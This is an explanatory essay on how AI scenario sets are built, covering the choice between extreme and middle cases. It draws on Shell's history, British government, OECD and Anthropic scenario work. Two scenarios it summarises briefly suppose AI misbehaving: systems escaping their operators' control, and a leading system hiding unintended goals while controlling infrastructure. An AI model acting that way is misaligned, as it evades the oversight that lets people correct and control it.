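# Building scenario sets for AI outcomes: extreme cases and plausible middle cases

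## What a scenario set is, and what its tails and centre are

A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, not a prediction that it will. A scenario set is a small group of scenarios presented together to represent a wider range of outcomes. Military planners, oil companies, banks and climate researchers have used such sets for decades. Governments, laboratories and forecasters now write them about artificial intelligence (AI). The British government, for example, published a set of five.

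Readers can keep only a handful of stories in mind, so a scenario set has to leave out nearly everything that could happen. Sets often pair a very good future with a very bad one. Critics often object that this is misleading because the likely outcomes lie in between. Whether they are right depends on what "in between" means and what the set is for.

### Scenarios, forecasts and sensitivity tests

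Scenario scholars have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) searched a library of scenario-planning literature going back to 1967, kept 77 definitions and counted the words. The definitions agreed more than the complaints suggest. They describe a scenario as a story about the future, driven mainly by outside forces. It should be possible and internally consistent, and it belongs to a set whose members differ in some way that matters. The most common words include "possible" and "plausible" but not "probable". Some of this agreement arises because most of the library belongs to one school, the "intuitive logics" tradition, which developed at the oil company Shell and whose followers judge scenarios by plausibility. Other schools start from the futures people prefer, or from those they think probable.

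Scenarios come in sets for a reason. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study of long-term policy, compares a single scenario to a one-legged stool.

Unlike a scenario, a forecast claims that something will happen, so it can be wrong. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982. It shrank by 1.8 per cent. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, uses this case to argue that forecasts are dangerous because they are often right: they assume that tomorrow will look like today, so they fail at the big shifts, when planners need them most. But nobody can score a scenario afterwards the way McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, scored those forecasters. A conditional forecast states what will happen if a given scenario comes true, so anyone can score it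 if the scenario does come true.

People also confuse scenarios with sensitivity tests, which change one input to a calculation, hold the others fixed and record how much the answer changes. Futurescreening (2015), summarising a study of Pierre Wack's private papers, separates the two because in the real world a single variable never changes alone. If oil costs $40 a barrel instead of $20, something caused the difference, perhaps a war or a new cartel, and that event will also have changed demand, taxes and investment. A scenario has to describe the event and trace these other effects.

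### From RAND to Shell

The word "scenario" passed from the theatre to Hollywood, where it became a term for a screenplay. Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote hypothetical stories about how wars might start and escalate. The humorist Leo Rosten named them "scenarios", after the older film term. In the account that Spaniol and Rowland retell, Kahn kept the name because it emphasised storytelling rather than forecasting.

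Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener defended the practice in Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, which Toffler's *The Futurists* (1972) credits to their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. They argued that scenarios counter "carry-over" thinking, the habit of assuming that the future will resemble the present even when everyone knows it cannot. Analysts writing scenarios also have to deal with details they could skip in an abstract discussion. Where real cases are scarce, as with nuclear war, scenarios can serve as artificial case histories. Some critics thought only a paranoid could invent such plots, and Kahn and Wiener replied that planners are responsible for considering the many ways things can go wrong. Other critics found the stories unrealistic. Kahn and Wiener answered that a scenario is not meant as a prediction, and that planners should not confine themselves to the most probable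 situations, because events that most observers would have found implausible keep happening.

Shell took up the idea at the end of the 1960s. Wack, an economist, was then working for its French company, which did not know how much natural gas would reach the market or whether France would liberalise its oil rules. Planners now use the term "critical uncertainties" for factors like these, which matter greatly to the outcome and are hard to predict. Taking two possibilities for each gave four scenarios, but they were of little use. Wack found that combining obvious uncertainties led only to obvious and conflicting strategies.

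Shell's first scenario set for the whole group fared no better. It had a "surprise-free" scenario that continued the existing plan, one in which oil-producing states tripled their tax take, one with low growth, and one with more coal and nuclear power. The set covered a wide range and each story was consistent, so it would have met most textbook definitions, but Shell's top managers could not use it. Wack calls such sets "first-generation" scenarios, since they mostly quantify uncertainties that are already obvious.

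The work changed when the planners studied the producing countries one by one. None had both ample oil reserves and ample ability to spend the income, so none had a reason to pump as much as the forecasts required. The planners concluded that a disruption was almost certain and that only its timing and size were unknown. In September 1972 they presented one family of scenarios in which the disruption happened and another that showed what would have to be true to avoid it. One scenario in the second family required three miracles at once: huge finds in every oil province, producers content to drain their reserves for money they could not use, and no war or accident while there was no spare capacity. It was meant to be unbelievable, so that managers who expected business as usual could see what would have to happen for them to be right.

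The oil shock of October 1973 made the method famous, but the evidence for it is weaker than its fame suggests. The main account comes from the man who ran the exercise, and his team had placed the disruption in 1975. He estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after hearing them. According to the magazine strategy+business, most companies that write scenarios struggle, as Shell did, to base real decisions on them.

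*A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of Wack in the *Journal of Management Development*, reports that his experience led him to object to sets with a high, a middle and a low case. He thought managers shown three scenarios along a single dimension are tempted to take the middle one as the most likely, and those shown an optimistic and a pessimistic one are tempted to split the difference. Either way they end up with a single forecast, which is what the set was supposed to replace. He wanted "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world", and his ideal set had three scenarios, the surprise-free one and two different worlds. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* recommends at least four, on the grounds that people shown three always pick the middle one. Both rules rest on practitioners' experience, and the proper way to check them is through experiments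 on readers.

A central scenario is meant to lie near the middle of the range of outcomes judged likely. Wack's surprise-free scenario had a different purpose, though the two are easy to confuse. He thought it rarely came to pass, but included it because managers reject a set in which they recognise nothing.

### Which middle?

In an invented example, failures of a new technology will cause an uncertain amount of damage next year. A distribution lists the possible amounts and the probability of each.

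| Damage ($ billion) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 19 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Damage × probability | 0 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.9 | 6 |

The mode, the single most likely value, is $1 billion. The median, the value with half the probability on each side, is $3 billion, where the running total of probability passes one half. The mean, the probability-weighted average, is $10 billion, the sum of the bottom row. "A central scenario" could legitimately refer to any of the three, although the largest is ten times the smallest.

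A percentile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. In this example, the tenth percentile, or P10, is 0 and the ninetieth, P90, is $19 billion. The tails are the low-probability outcomes at either end. A range from P10 to P90 leaves out the $120 billion disaster, which has a one in twenty chance of happening and accounts for six tenths of the mean. If the disaster cost $1,200 billion instead, the mean would rise to $64 billion, but the mode and the median would not change.

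A tail is heavy when its probabilities fall so slowly that extreme outcomes contribute much of the mean. If damage ten times as large is a hundred times as rare, each tenfold increase in damage adds only a tenth as much to the mean as the previous one, and an analyst can soon ignore larger outcomes. If damage ten times as large is only ten times as rare, each increase adds as much as the last. The mean then depends on the maximum possible damage, which is usually unknown.

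Some distributions have two peaks with little probability between them. For example, a forecaster might rate how much of an industry a technology will take over on a scale from 0 to 100, and put 45 per cent of the probability below 10, 45 per cent above 90 and 10 per cent in between, spread evenly within each range. The mean and the median are both 50, but the chance of a result within ten points of 50 is only 2.5 per cent. A scenario based on the mean or the median would therefore describe a very unlikely future.

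A scenario set has tails and a centre only if its scenarios can be placed along a single scale. AI scenarios tend to differ in several respects at once (how capable the systems are, who controls them, how many people lose their jobs), so somebody must first choose what to measure.

### Three purposes, three different sets

In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that use scenarios, 21 of them mainly about AI. They found five main uses, including anticipating threats, provoking ethical reflection and learning what the people affected want. Outside such research, readers often hope a scenario set will tell them what is likely, which is not among the five uses. That purpose is worth separating from two others, testing plans and widening thinking.

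A scenario set meant to inform people about what is likely should cover the most probable outcomes. It needs a central scenario, labelled as the mean, median or mode, and some indication of how widely outcomes could vary. McKinsey gives planners similar advice, telling them to identify the most probable scenario and make it the base case. If the probability distribution has two peaks, the set needs a scenario for each but doesn't need one for the gap between them. A utopia and a catastrophe, presented alone and without probabilities, serve this purpose badly unless the peaks are at those extremes.

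Planners should test a plan against scenarios in which it might fail. These scenarios need to be credible, but their probability matters less. McKinsey describes an investment bank that in 2001 took a 5 per cent fall in revenue as its worst case and then met a far worse downturn. Governments guard against that mistake by preparing for a reasonable worst case, a scenario that is severe but credible. Planners should also test for the opposite mistake of over-preparing. Shell's planners wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil shock came five or fifteen years late, and used them to measure how much the company would regret having prepared for it. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) names two faults in sets used to test plans. Some sets contain only scenarios close to business as usual, and others mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily,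 so that a plan may pass or fail because of which scenarios happened to be chosen.

When the aim is to widen people's thinking, a scenario can be useful because it is improbable. Shell's three miracles and much of Kahn's writing worked this way. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) continues this approach with a version of the Shell-derived method that trains risk assessors to expect surprises. The right scenarios for this purpose depend on what the audience already believes, so one that would startle an oil executive in 1972 might be familiar to an energy minister in 1974.

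The same document can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. A government can reasonably write a catastrophe scenario to test its emergency plans, but a newspaper reader who takes the scenario for a prediction will come away with a false belief.

### The dispute

One argument for including middle scenarios is that most readers have no probability distribution of their own in which to place the extremes. If they see only the best and worst extremes, they learn nothing about the futures they will most probably live in, and they may prepare for neither extreme or swing between hope and dread. McKinsey similarly argues that people who have to make decisions deserve a specific view of the future. Wack quotes a historical argument from the sociologist William Ogburn, that social trends seldom turn quickly and revolutions are rare. The case for the middle is weak where it assumes that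 the probability distribution has a single peak. If AI either stalls or transforms the economy, with little probability in between, the moderate scenario is the misleading one.

Those who want the extremes shown can accept that middle outcomes are more likely, but argue that decisions should depend on probability multiplied by magnitude. In the invented example above, the outcome with a 5 per cent chance accounts for more of the expected damage than all the others together. McKinsey favours a base case but also warns against leaving out the tails, and observes that bankers before the 2008 crisis drew false comfort from models of what would happen 99 per cent of the time. The argument depends on the estimates used, and a small probability of an enormous loss is very hard to estimate. Changing the 5 per cent to half a per cent would make the example much weaker. High stakes also do not justify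 presenting an extreme outcome as likely.

Lempert and colleagues reject the premise, shared by the other two positions, that we can know where the middle is. They argue that we can't under deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the list of outcomes. One invention or political upheaval could dominate the long-term future, and there is no way of knowing how likely such an event is. Asking experts does not help much, because they consistently underestimate how often they will be surprised. The parties to a dispute will also pick whatever probabilities favour the policy they already want. Lempert and colleagues would have a computer generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, and would then look for a policy that does reasonably well across most of them.

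They wrote about horizons of decades to a century and accept that probabilities work for many short-term problems, so their argument applies more strongly to AI in 2050 than to AI two years from now. Their method still requires judgement about likelihood, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to put into the computer. Leaving a future out has the same effect on the plan as giving it a probability of zero.

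## Combining several uncertainties into a few scenarios

Planners who write scenarios by hand usually start by listing the factors that matter most and describing the two ends of each. They then combine the ends of different factors, discard the combinations that make no sense, and choose a few of the rest. Each step affects how extreme the finished scenarios are, often in ways nobody intended.

### The British scenarios of 2023

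The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers and officials, wrote its first five AI scenarios for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes the method. With help from more than 70 experts, the office listed 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI will be, who will own it and have access to it, how safe it will be, how much people will use it, and how far countries will cooperate.

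The office then turned each critical uncertainty into an axis by writing two "plausible but extreme" outcomes for 2030. At the low end of the capability axis, AI improves gradually and answers requests under human oversight. At the high end, it can act without human input, even in the physical world, and can improve itself and set its own goals.

The grouping made these ends more extreme, because AI reaches the high end of the capability axis only if several things come true together. If four of them were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four coming true would be one in sixteen. Progress on one probably helps with the others, so the actual odds are better than that. But many unremarkable futures still fit neither end, such as one in which AI carries out long tasks alone while people set its goals.

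Five axes with two ends each give 32 combinations. GO-Science acknowledges that this was an "unrealistically binary simplification", which it needed to reach a manageable number before putting the detail back. It checked all 40 pairings of ends from different axes and removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. Each pair appears in eight of the 32 combinations, so ruling out a few pairs removes many combinations. Thirteen remained, and experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting enough.

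In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release powerful open-source models, which cause serious harm through misuse and accidents. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", businesses use narrower systems from big technology firms to automate jobs, and the public turns against them. In "AI 'Wild West'", many companies and states run moderately capable systems, and tools made for malicious use become more common. In "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", highly capable systems spread quickly through the economy, and one may have become too general for anyone to test fully. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than many expected, and investors start looking for other technologies to back.

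All 32 starting combinations consisted entirely of extremes, so neither the consistency check nor the vote could have produced a central scenario. Only the last step, writing the stories, allowed some moderation. For example, the Wild West scenario has "moderately capable" systems, which lie somewhere between the two ends of the capability axis.

The office also left out any new policy by the British government, so that officials could test their own ideas against the scenarios. Most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require such policy, so it included no largely benign scenario. It acknowledged that the government was unlikely to do nothing until 2030. Leaving out new policy makes sense for testing plans, but it probably makes the set gloomier than the likely futures.

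### The 2026 edition

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set. The office kept most of the framework but made labour displacement a sixth axis, because how widely people use AI is separate from how it affects their jobs. It also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on every axis. The scores below come from the section headings, which differ slightly from the published charts. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that access is cheap.

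| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Progress slows in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, legal and social limits keep AI from doing much unsupervised. AI adds little to economic growth, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download come close to the best proprietary ones. Both firms and attackers adapt them cheaply, and a few systems escape their operators' control and cause outages.

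AI keeps improving in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy until it can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most tasks, unemployment stays stable, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, most firms automate many of their remote jobs, and only half of the people they replace find new work. In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system controls critical infrastructure while hiding goals that its developers never intended.

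Of the 30 scores, 14 are extremes (1 or 5) and seven are at the midpoint (3). In 2023 every value was an extreme until the writing began, so the finer scale has cut the share of extremes to just under half. That could still be too many, depending on how likely the extremes are, which the office did not estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that on each axis a score of 3 has a 40 per cent chance, 2 and 4 have 20 per cent each, and 1 and 5 have 10 per cent each, and that the axes are independent. Thirty scores drawn at random would then contain about six extremes instead of 14. But about three in four futures would have at least one extreme score, and only one in 244 would score 3 on every axis.

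Even if the moderate outcome is the most likely on every axis, a future that is moderate on all of them is rare, so a representative set would consist mostly of scenarios with one or two extremes. Take-Off has four, which would be very unusual unless those extremes tend to cause one another. They might, as in the story, where an arms race leads governments and companies to neglect safety and adopt AI in a hurry.

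A score of 3 is also only the midpoint of a scale the office drew up, not a median, and the scale has changed over time. In 2023, the low end of the capability scale described AI that answered requests. This was out of date by 2026, because developers had built agents that carry out long tasks with little human help. A capability score of 1 now describes systems that write nearly all code by 2030.

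The office added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The scenario scores 5 on both security and cooperation, so it makes the set less gloomy than the first edition but doesn't add a moderate case. The new edition keeps the rule against including British policy, but Augmented Growth stretches it, because the allies that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs.

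GO-Science acknowledges that its scenarios omit a possible future in which law, habit or restricted access keeps very capable AI out of many workplaces, and fewer people lose their jobs as a result. The scenarios omit it because GO-Science generally assumed that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. Assumptions about which outcomes go together can therefore exclude moderate futures as well as extreme ones.

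### Two-by-two matrices

Perhaps the most common way to write exploratory scenarios uses only two axes. Planners choose the two factors that seem most important and most uncertain, combine the two ends of each into four scenarios, and fill in everything else by intuition (Seeve and Vilkkumaa, 2022, *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*). For example, a project on the landscape of New England combined local or global connections with low or high innovation in the use of natural resources.

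The matrix is easy to use and produces four clearly different stories. Seeve and Vilkkumaa also report complaints that the scenarios can be obvious, as Wack found with his first four at Shell, and that it may be too hard to work out mentally how all the other factors would respond. Each of the four scenarios combines an extreme outcome of one uncertainty with an extreme outcome of the other, and some critics think this focus on extremes needlessly polarises people's thinking.

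Adding a middle value to each axis is a simple remedy. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, gives an example with three possibilities for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do): business as usual, arrival in about 20 years, or arrival in about five. It combines these with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe. Only four of the nine resulting scenarios pair two extreme values, and one pairs the two middle values. But the number of combinations grows quickly as axes are added, and six axes with three values each give 729.

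*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. It introduces them with two variables, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates or several compete, but five scenarios are too many to fit one per cell in a two-by-two matrix.

The two variables are mainly a guide for readers. The Centre for Future Generations says it started with 25 factors and kept nine, leaving out those that mostly cause the others or follow from them. It dropped job losses, for instance, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. Each of the nine is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. Together, the questions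 give 512 combinations of answers.

The team then looked for pairs and triplets of answers to rule out. It considered an arms race unrealistic if AI could not speed up AI research, because governments would have too little reason to run one. It also left out the combination of freely available powerful models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the team wanted a small set. Ruling out one pair of answers removes a quarter of all combinations, which is 128 in this case. A reader who sees only the finished set cannot tell whether a milder future is missing because it is implausible or because the team found it less useful.

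The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but outside reviewers suggested that a long standoff was also possible. Arms Race now has an ending for each, which restores some moderation to the scenarios. One of Plateau's endings is also mild, with investors losing interest in giant models while cheap and useful AI spreads slowly enough for most people to adapt.

### Morphological and cross-impact analysis

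Both the British office and the think tank used versions of general morphological analysis. The analyst draws a table with a column for each factor and lists the factor's possible levels below it. A scenario takes one level from every column. A factor can have more than two levels, and the levels need not be extreme. In Seeve and Vilkkumaa's example of a Finnish electricity company, three factors have four levels each and three have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations.

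Nobody can assess that many combinations one by one, so experts judge pairs of levels. The Finnish table contains 183 pairs. Each combination contains 15 of them, and the analyst can add up their scores to see how consistent the whole combination is. Other analysts discard a combination as soon as one pair looks inconsistent. Seeve and Vilkkumaa object that this can exclude an interesting future because of a single judgement.

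Two levels may be compatible without either making the other more likely. In cross-impact analysis, experts therefore also judge how the factors influence one another. In the version that Seeve and Vilkkumaa describe, the experts estimate how probable each level is, both on its own and given the others, and the analyst then calculates which combinations are likely. Cross-impact balance analysis replaces the probabilities with scores for the direction and strength of each influence.

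In this invented example with three factors, AI progress is slow or fast, adoption is limited or wide, and safety rules are loose or strict. Positive numbers indicate faster progress, wider adoption or stricter rules.

| Influence of | on progress | on adoption | on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Wide adoption | +2 | – | +1 |
| Strict rules | −1 | −1 | – |

The opposite levels (slow, limited, loose) have the same influences with the signs reversed. A combination is consistent if the influences on each factor, added together, push it towards the level it already has. For example, if progress is fast, adoption is wide and rules are strict, progress receives +2 from wide adoption and −1 from strict rules. The total is +1, so progress stays fast. Adoption also receives a total of +1 and stays wide. The rules receive +2 and stay strict, so the combination is consistent.

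The most alarming combination, fast progress and wide adoption with loose rules, drops out of the set because fast progress and wide adoption push the rules towards strict. Only two of the eight combinations pass. One has fast progress, wide adoption and strict rules, and the other has slow progress, limited adoption and loose rules.

That result depends on the two +1 scores in the last column, which are based on the belief that governments tighten rules when AI advances and spreads. If competition makes them loosen rules instead, both scores become −1. The combinations that pass are then fast progress with wide adoption and loose rules, and slow progress with limited adoption and strict rules. Whether the first, alarming combination passes therefore depends on one judgement about how governments behave. Fast progress with limited adoption, which the British office also left out, fails either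 way because progress and adoption reinforce each other strongly in this table.

Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi point out in *Polyscene* (2026) that these methods give an end state without the events that lead to it. Their program builds chains of events and keeps one for each different outcome it can reach within a set number of steps. They gave it six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Across the eight outcomes it produced, five of the 15 pairs of countries were at war, including all three pairs that actually went to war by the start of 2026. This is weak evidence of foresight, because those wars had already happened when the test was run.

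### Choosing for diversity

Hundreds of combinations can pass a consistency check, but planners need about five. One approach is to have a computer find the set whose members differ most from each other. *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios* (Tietje, 2005) proposes such a method. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) presents another, designed to work even when people are unsure what counts as a diverse set. It applies the method to food security planning.

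Whether such a program discards the central scenario depends on how the analyst measures difference. If the analyst treats each scenario as a point in a six-dimensional space, with one dimension for each British axis, there are five corners that are all at least 6.9 units apart. The scenario that scores 3 on every axis is never more than 4.9 units from any other, so a program that selects five scenarios with the largest possible gaps will always leave it out. If the analyst instead counts the axes on which two scenarios differ, the central scenario differs from every corner on all six, so the program can keep it. If the axes have only two ends, as in 2023, there is no central scenario to keep.

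Seeve and Vilkkumaa warn that programs of this type can omit some levels, including ones that the participants thought plausible and relevant. Their own program, which they tried with Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, finds the smallest sets of combinations that include every level at least once, then selects the most consistent of those sets. Each middle level therefore appears in at least one combination, but not necessarily with other middle levels, so the set may still lack a central scenario.

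Analysts can also choose scenarios that match what experts expect. Convergence Analysis describes a study in which Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts on 14 factors, which can be combined in more than 15 million ways. They then used a computer to find four scenarios that matched the main clusters of answers. This method includes a middle case if experts expect one, and represents both camps separately if experts are split. The quality of the scenarios depends on the experts' forecasts, and AI experts disagree widely.

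### When corners test a plan better

Carlsen and colleagues object to scenario sets that stay close to business as usual, and want the scenarios used to test a plan to differ as much as possible. They found that the storylines behind the emissions scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, could have been more diverse. They consider this a fault because governments may have so much to adapt to.

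Their argument is strong for plans that do steadily worse as each factor moves in one direction, because the worst result then always lies at a corner, where every factor is at an extreme. For example, an unemployment benefit costs more with every job lost, so a treasury that can afford it in the most extreme scenario can afford it in all the milder ones, and testing the central scenarios adds nothing.

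Other plans work in the extreme cases but fail in a middle one. Suppose a ministry has a small retraining programme and an emergency income scheme that starts when unemployment rises above recession levels. The programme is large enough for Slow Burn, where few people lose their jobs, and unemployment rises far enough in Take-Off to start the scheme. But in Open Frontier, many workers lose their jobs and then find others at much lower pay. The retraining programme is too small for them, and unemployment never rises far enough to start the scheme. A ministry that tested its plan only against the extremes of displacement would miss this failure.

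*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) offers a way round this. Planners start with many computer simulations and choose a few scenarios that reveal a policy's weaknesses and differ from one another. These scenarios can come from a corner or from the centre, depending on where the policy fails. The method needs a model that can calculate how the policy performs in each future, and such a model would be hard to build for AI. Without one, planners can still look for the points where their plan switches from one response to another, and write a scenario for each.

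## Ordering AI scenarios from slow to fast, and writing a single detailed path

Some writers of AI scenarios vary one thing, usually how fast AI improves, instead of combining several uncertainties, and describe a few points along the line from slow to fast. Others write a single path in detail. A set built along a line has a middle, which a set of corners lacks, so it can include a plausible middle case. But Wack warned that managers tend to take the middle case as a forecast. And when the line measures speed, the middle speed does not necessarily lead to a moderate outcome for people.

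### The OECD's four speeds

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In Progress Stalls, the best AI systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. In Progress Slows, AI systems keep improving, but at a falling rate. In Progress Continues, the five years to 2030 bring as much change as the five before. In Progress Accelerates, AI matches people in most or all cognitive abilities.

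Each scenario has a precedent in another technology. Airliners got faster until about 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. The discovery of antibiotics slowed once researchers had found the easy ones. The power of computer chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades, and the cost of reading DNA fell at an even faster rate.

Nine indicators of ability define the scenarios. Each indicator has five levels, and level 5 is roughly human performance. The Stalls scenario keeps the levels that the OECD gave to the best systems of late 2024.

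| Indicator | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Checking its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
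| Total | 22 | 26 | 33 | 43 |

The totals in the last row are only a rough guide, since a step from 2 to 3 may not equal a step from 4 to 5. They show that the scenarios are unevenly spaced. The midpoint between Stalls and Accelerates is 32.5, almost exactly the total for Continues. The middle of this range is therefore closer to five more years of rapid progress than to a slowdown.

The scenarios come without probabilities. The experts consulted expected AI abilities to fall around Slows and Continues, though all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Having four scenarios helps because there is no single middle one that readers could mistake for the forecast.

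Placing the scenarios on a single line from slow to fast requires assuming that the nine abilities keep improving at their present relative rates. Eight variants, two for each scenario, relax this assumption. In Simple Robots, for example, general progress slows but robots learn to cope with clutter, weather and changing light. In Forgetful AI, most abilities advance quickly but systems still cannot retain what they learn on the job, which also holds back their problem solving and social skills. A government planning for care homes or warehouses might find these variants more useful than the four main scenarios.

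The timing of Accelerates, at the fast end of the line, also depends on a figure that the authors call "relatively arbitrary". They measure progress partly by the length of task that AI can complete, and they assume that each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the last. By their calculations, the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30 per cent less time than the last, in 2034 if it took 3 per cent less, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

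### How the slow cases have aged

Readers can use the task lengths to check the slow scenarios against later results. The lengths use a measure from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes half the time. For software work in mid-2030, Hobbs and colleagues give 4 hours in Stalls, 2 days in Slows, 24 days in Continues and more than a month in Accelerates. They count a month as 43,830 minutes, so a day means 24 hours of work, and 24 days come to more than 14 forty-hour weeks.

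The scenarios use evidence up to October 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That is at least four times the task length in the Stalls scenario, reached four years before the scenario's date. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is unclear how far the model exceeds 16 hours.

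The result is also ahead of the faster lines. In Slows, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, and reaching 16 hours from the starting point of 137 minutes would take a little over two years. That starting point was already low, since the paper itself reports 217 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. But even from 217 minutes, the steady seven-month doubling in Continues would not reach 16 hours until about November 2026.

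Mathematics has moved in the same direction. According to the paper, AI went from solving 2 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in 2024 to 20 per cent in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the benchmark's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* In the Stalls scenario, AI in 2030 can do only some university-level mathematics.

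AI could still improve quickly until 2027 and then plateau, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but the plateau would be higher than the one they describe. They also expected the fastest gains in software and mathematics, because a computer can check the answers and developers can train on the result, so success there is weak evidence about robots or social skills.

The fixed level of AI capability at the bottom of the set has become outdated. As AI improves, the lowest scenario becomes impossible, and the published middle moves towards the slow end of what can still happen. The British office had the same problem and revised its low end in 2026. A slow scenario stays plausible for longer if scenario writers define it by a rate of progress from the present and reset the starting level whenever they republish.

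### An economic model with three settings

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) orders its scenarios by how much AI changes the American economy. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September 2026, and Anthropic's Economics team built the model, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's interactive version for the public. Anthropic sells AI to the businesses whose behaviour the model describes, so it has a stake in how people see AI's economic effects. It did ask outside economists for comments and published some of their criticisms.

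The model treats the economy as a very large number of tasks. AI makes some of them cheaper, and output rises. AI also takes over some tasks from people in "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), who make up about 62 per cent of employees. Some of these workers must find jobs elsewhere, and unemployment rises while they search. The baseline for each scenario is the same economy without AI.

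| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs for 2030** | | | |
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results in 2030** | | | |
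| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Two further inputs set how easily displaced workers change occupation and how quickly firms advertise new jobs. Both matter because unemployment depends on how many workers lose their jobs and how quickly they are rehired.

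The results vary much more than the inputs because the model multiplies the first three inputs together. In the model's units (logarithms, for the productivity gain), each of these inputs is 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme case as in the modest one, so their product and the effect on GDP are both 20 times as large. An analyst can therefore reach an extreme scenario by combining several assumptions that are each only fairly bold.

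The substantial case's name places it between the modest and extreme cases, but the authors attach no probabilities, so it is not a mean, median or mode. Halfway between the modest effect of 1.6 per cent and the extreme one of 32.4 per cent is 17 per cent, about double the substantial case. The substantial case is closer to the middle in ratios, at five times the modest effect and a quarter of the extreme one. The median answers in an accompanying survey of American adults also imply an economy close to the substantial case.

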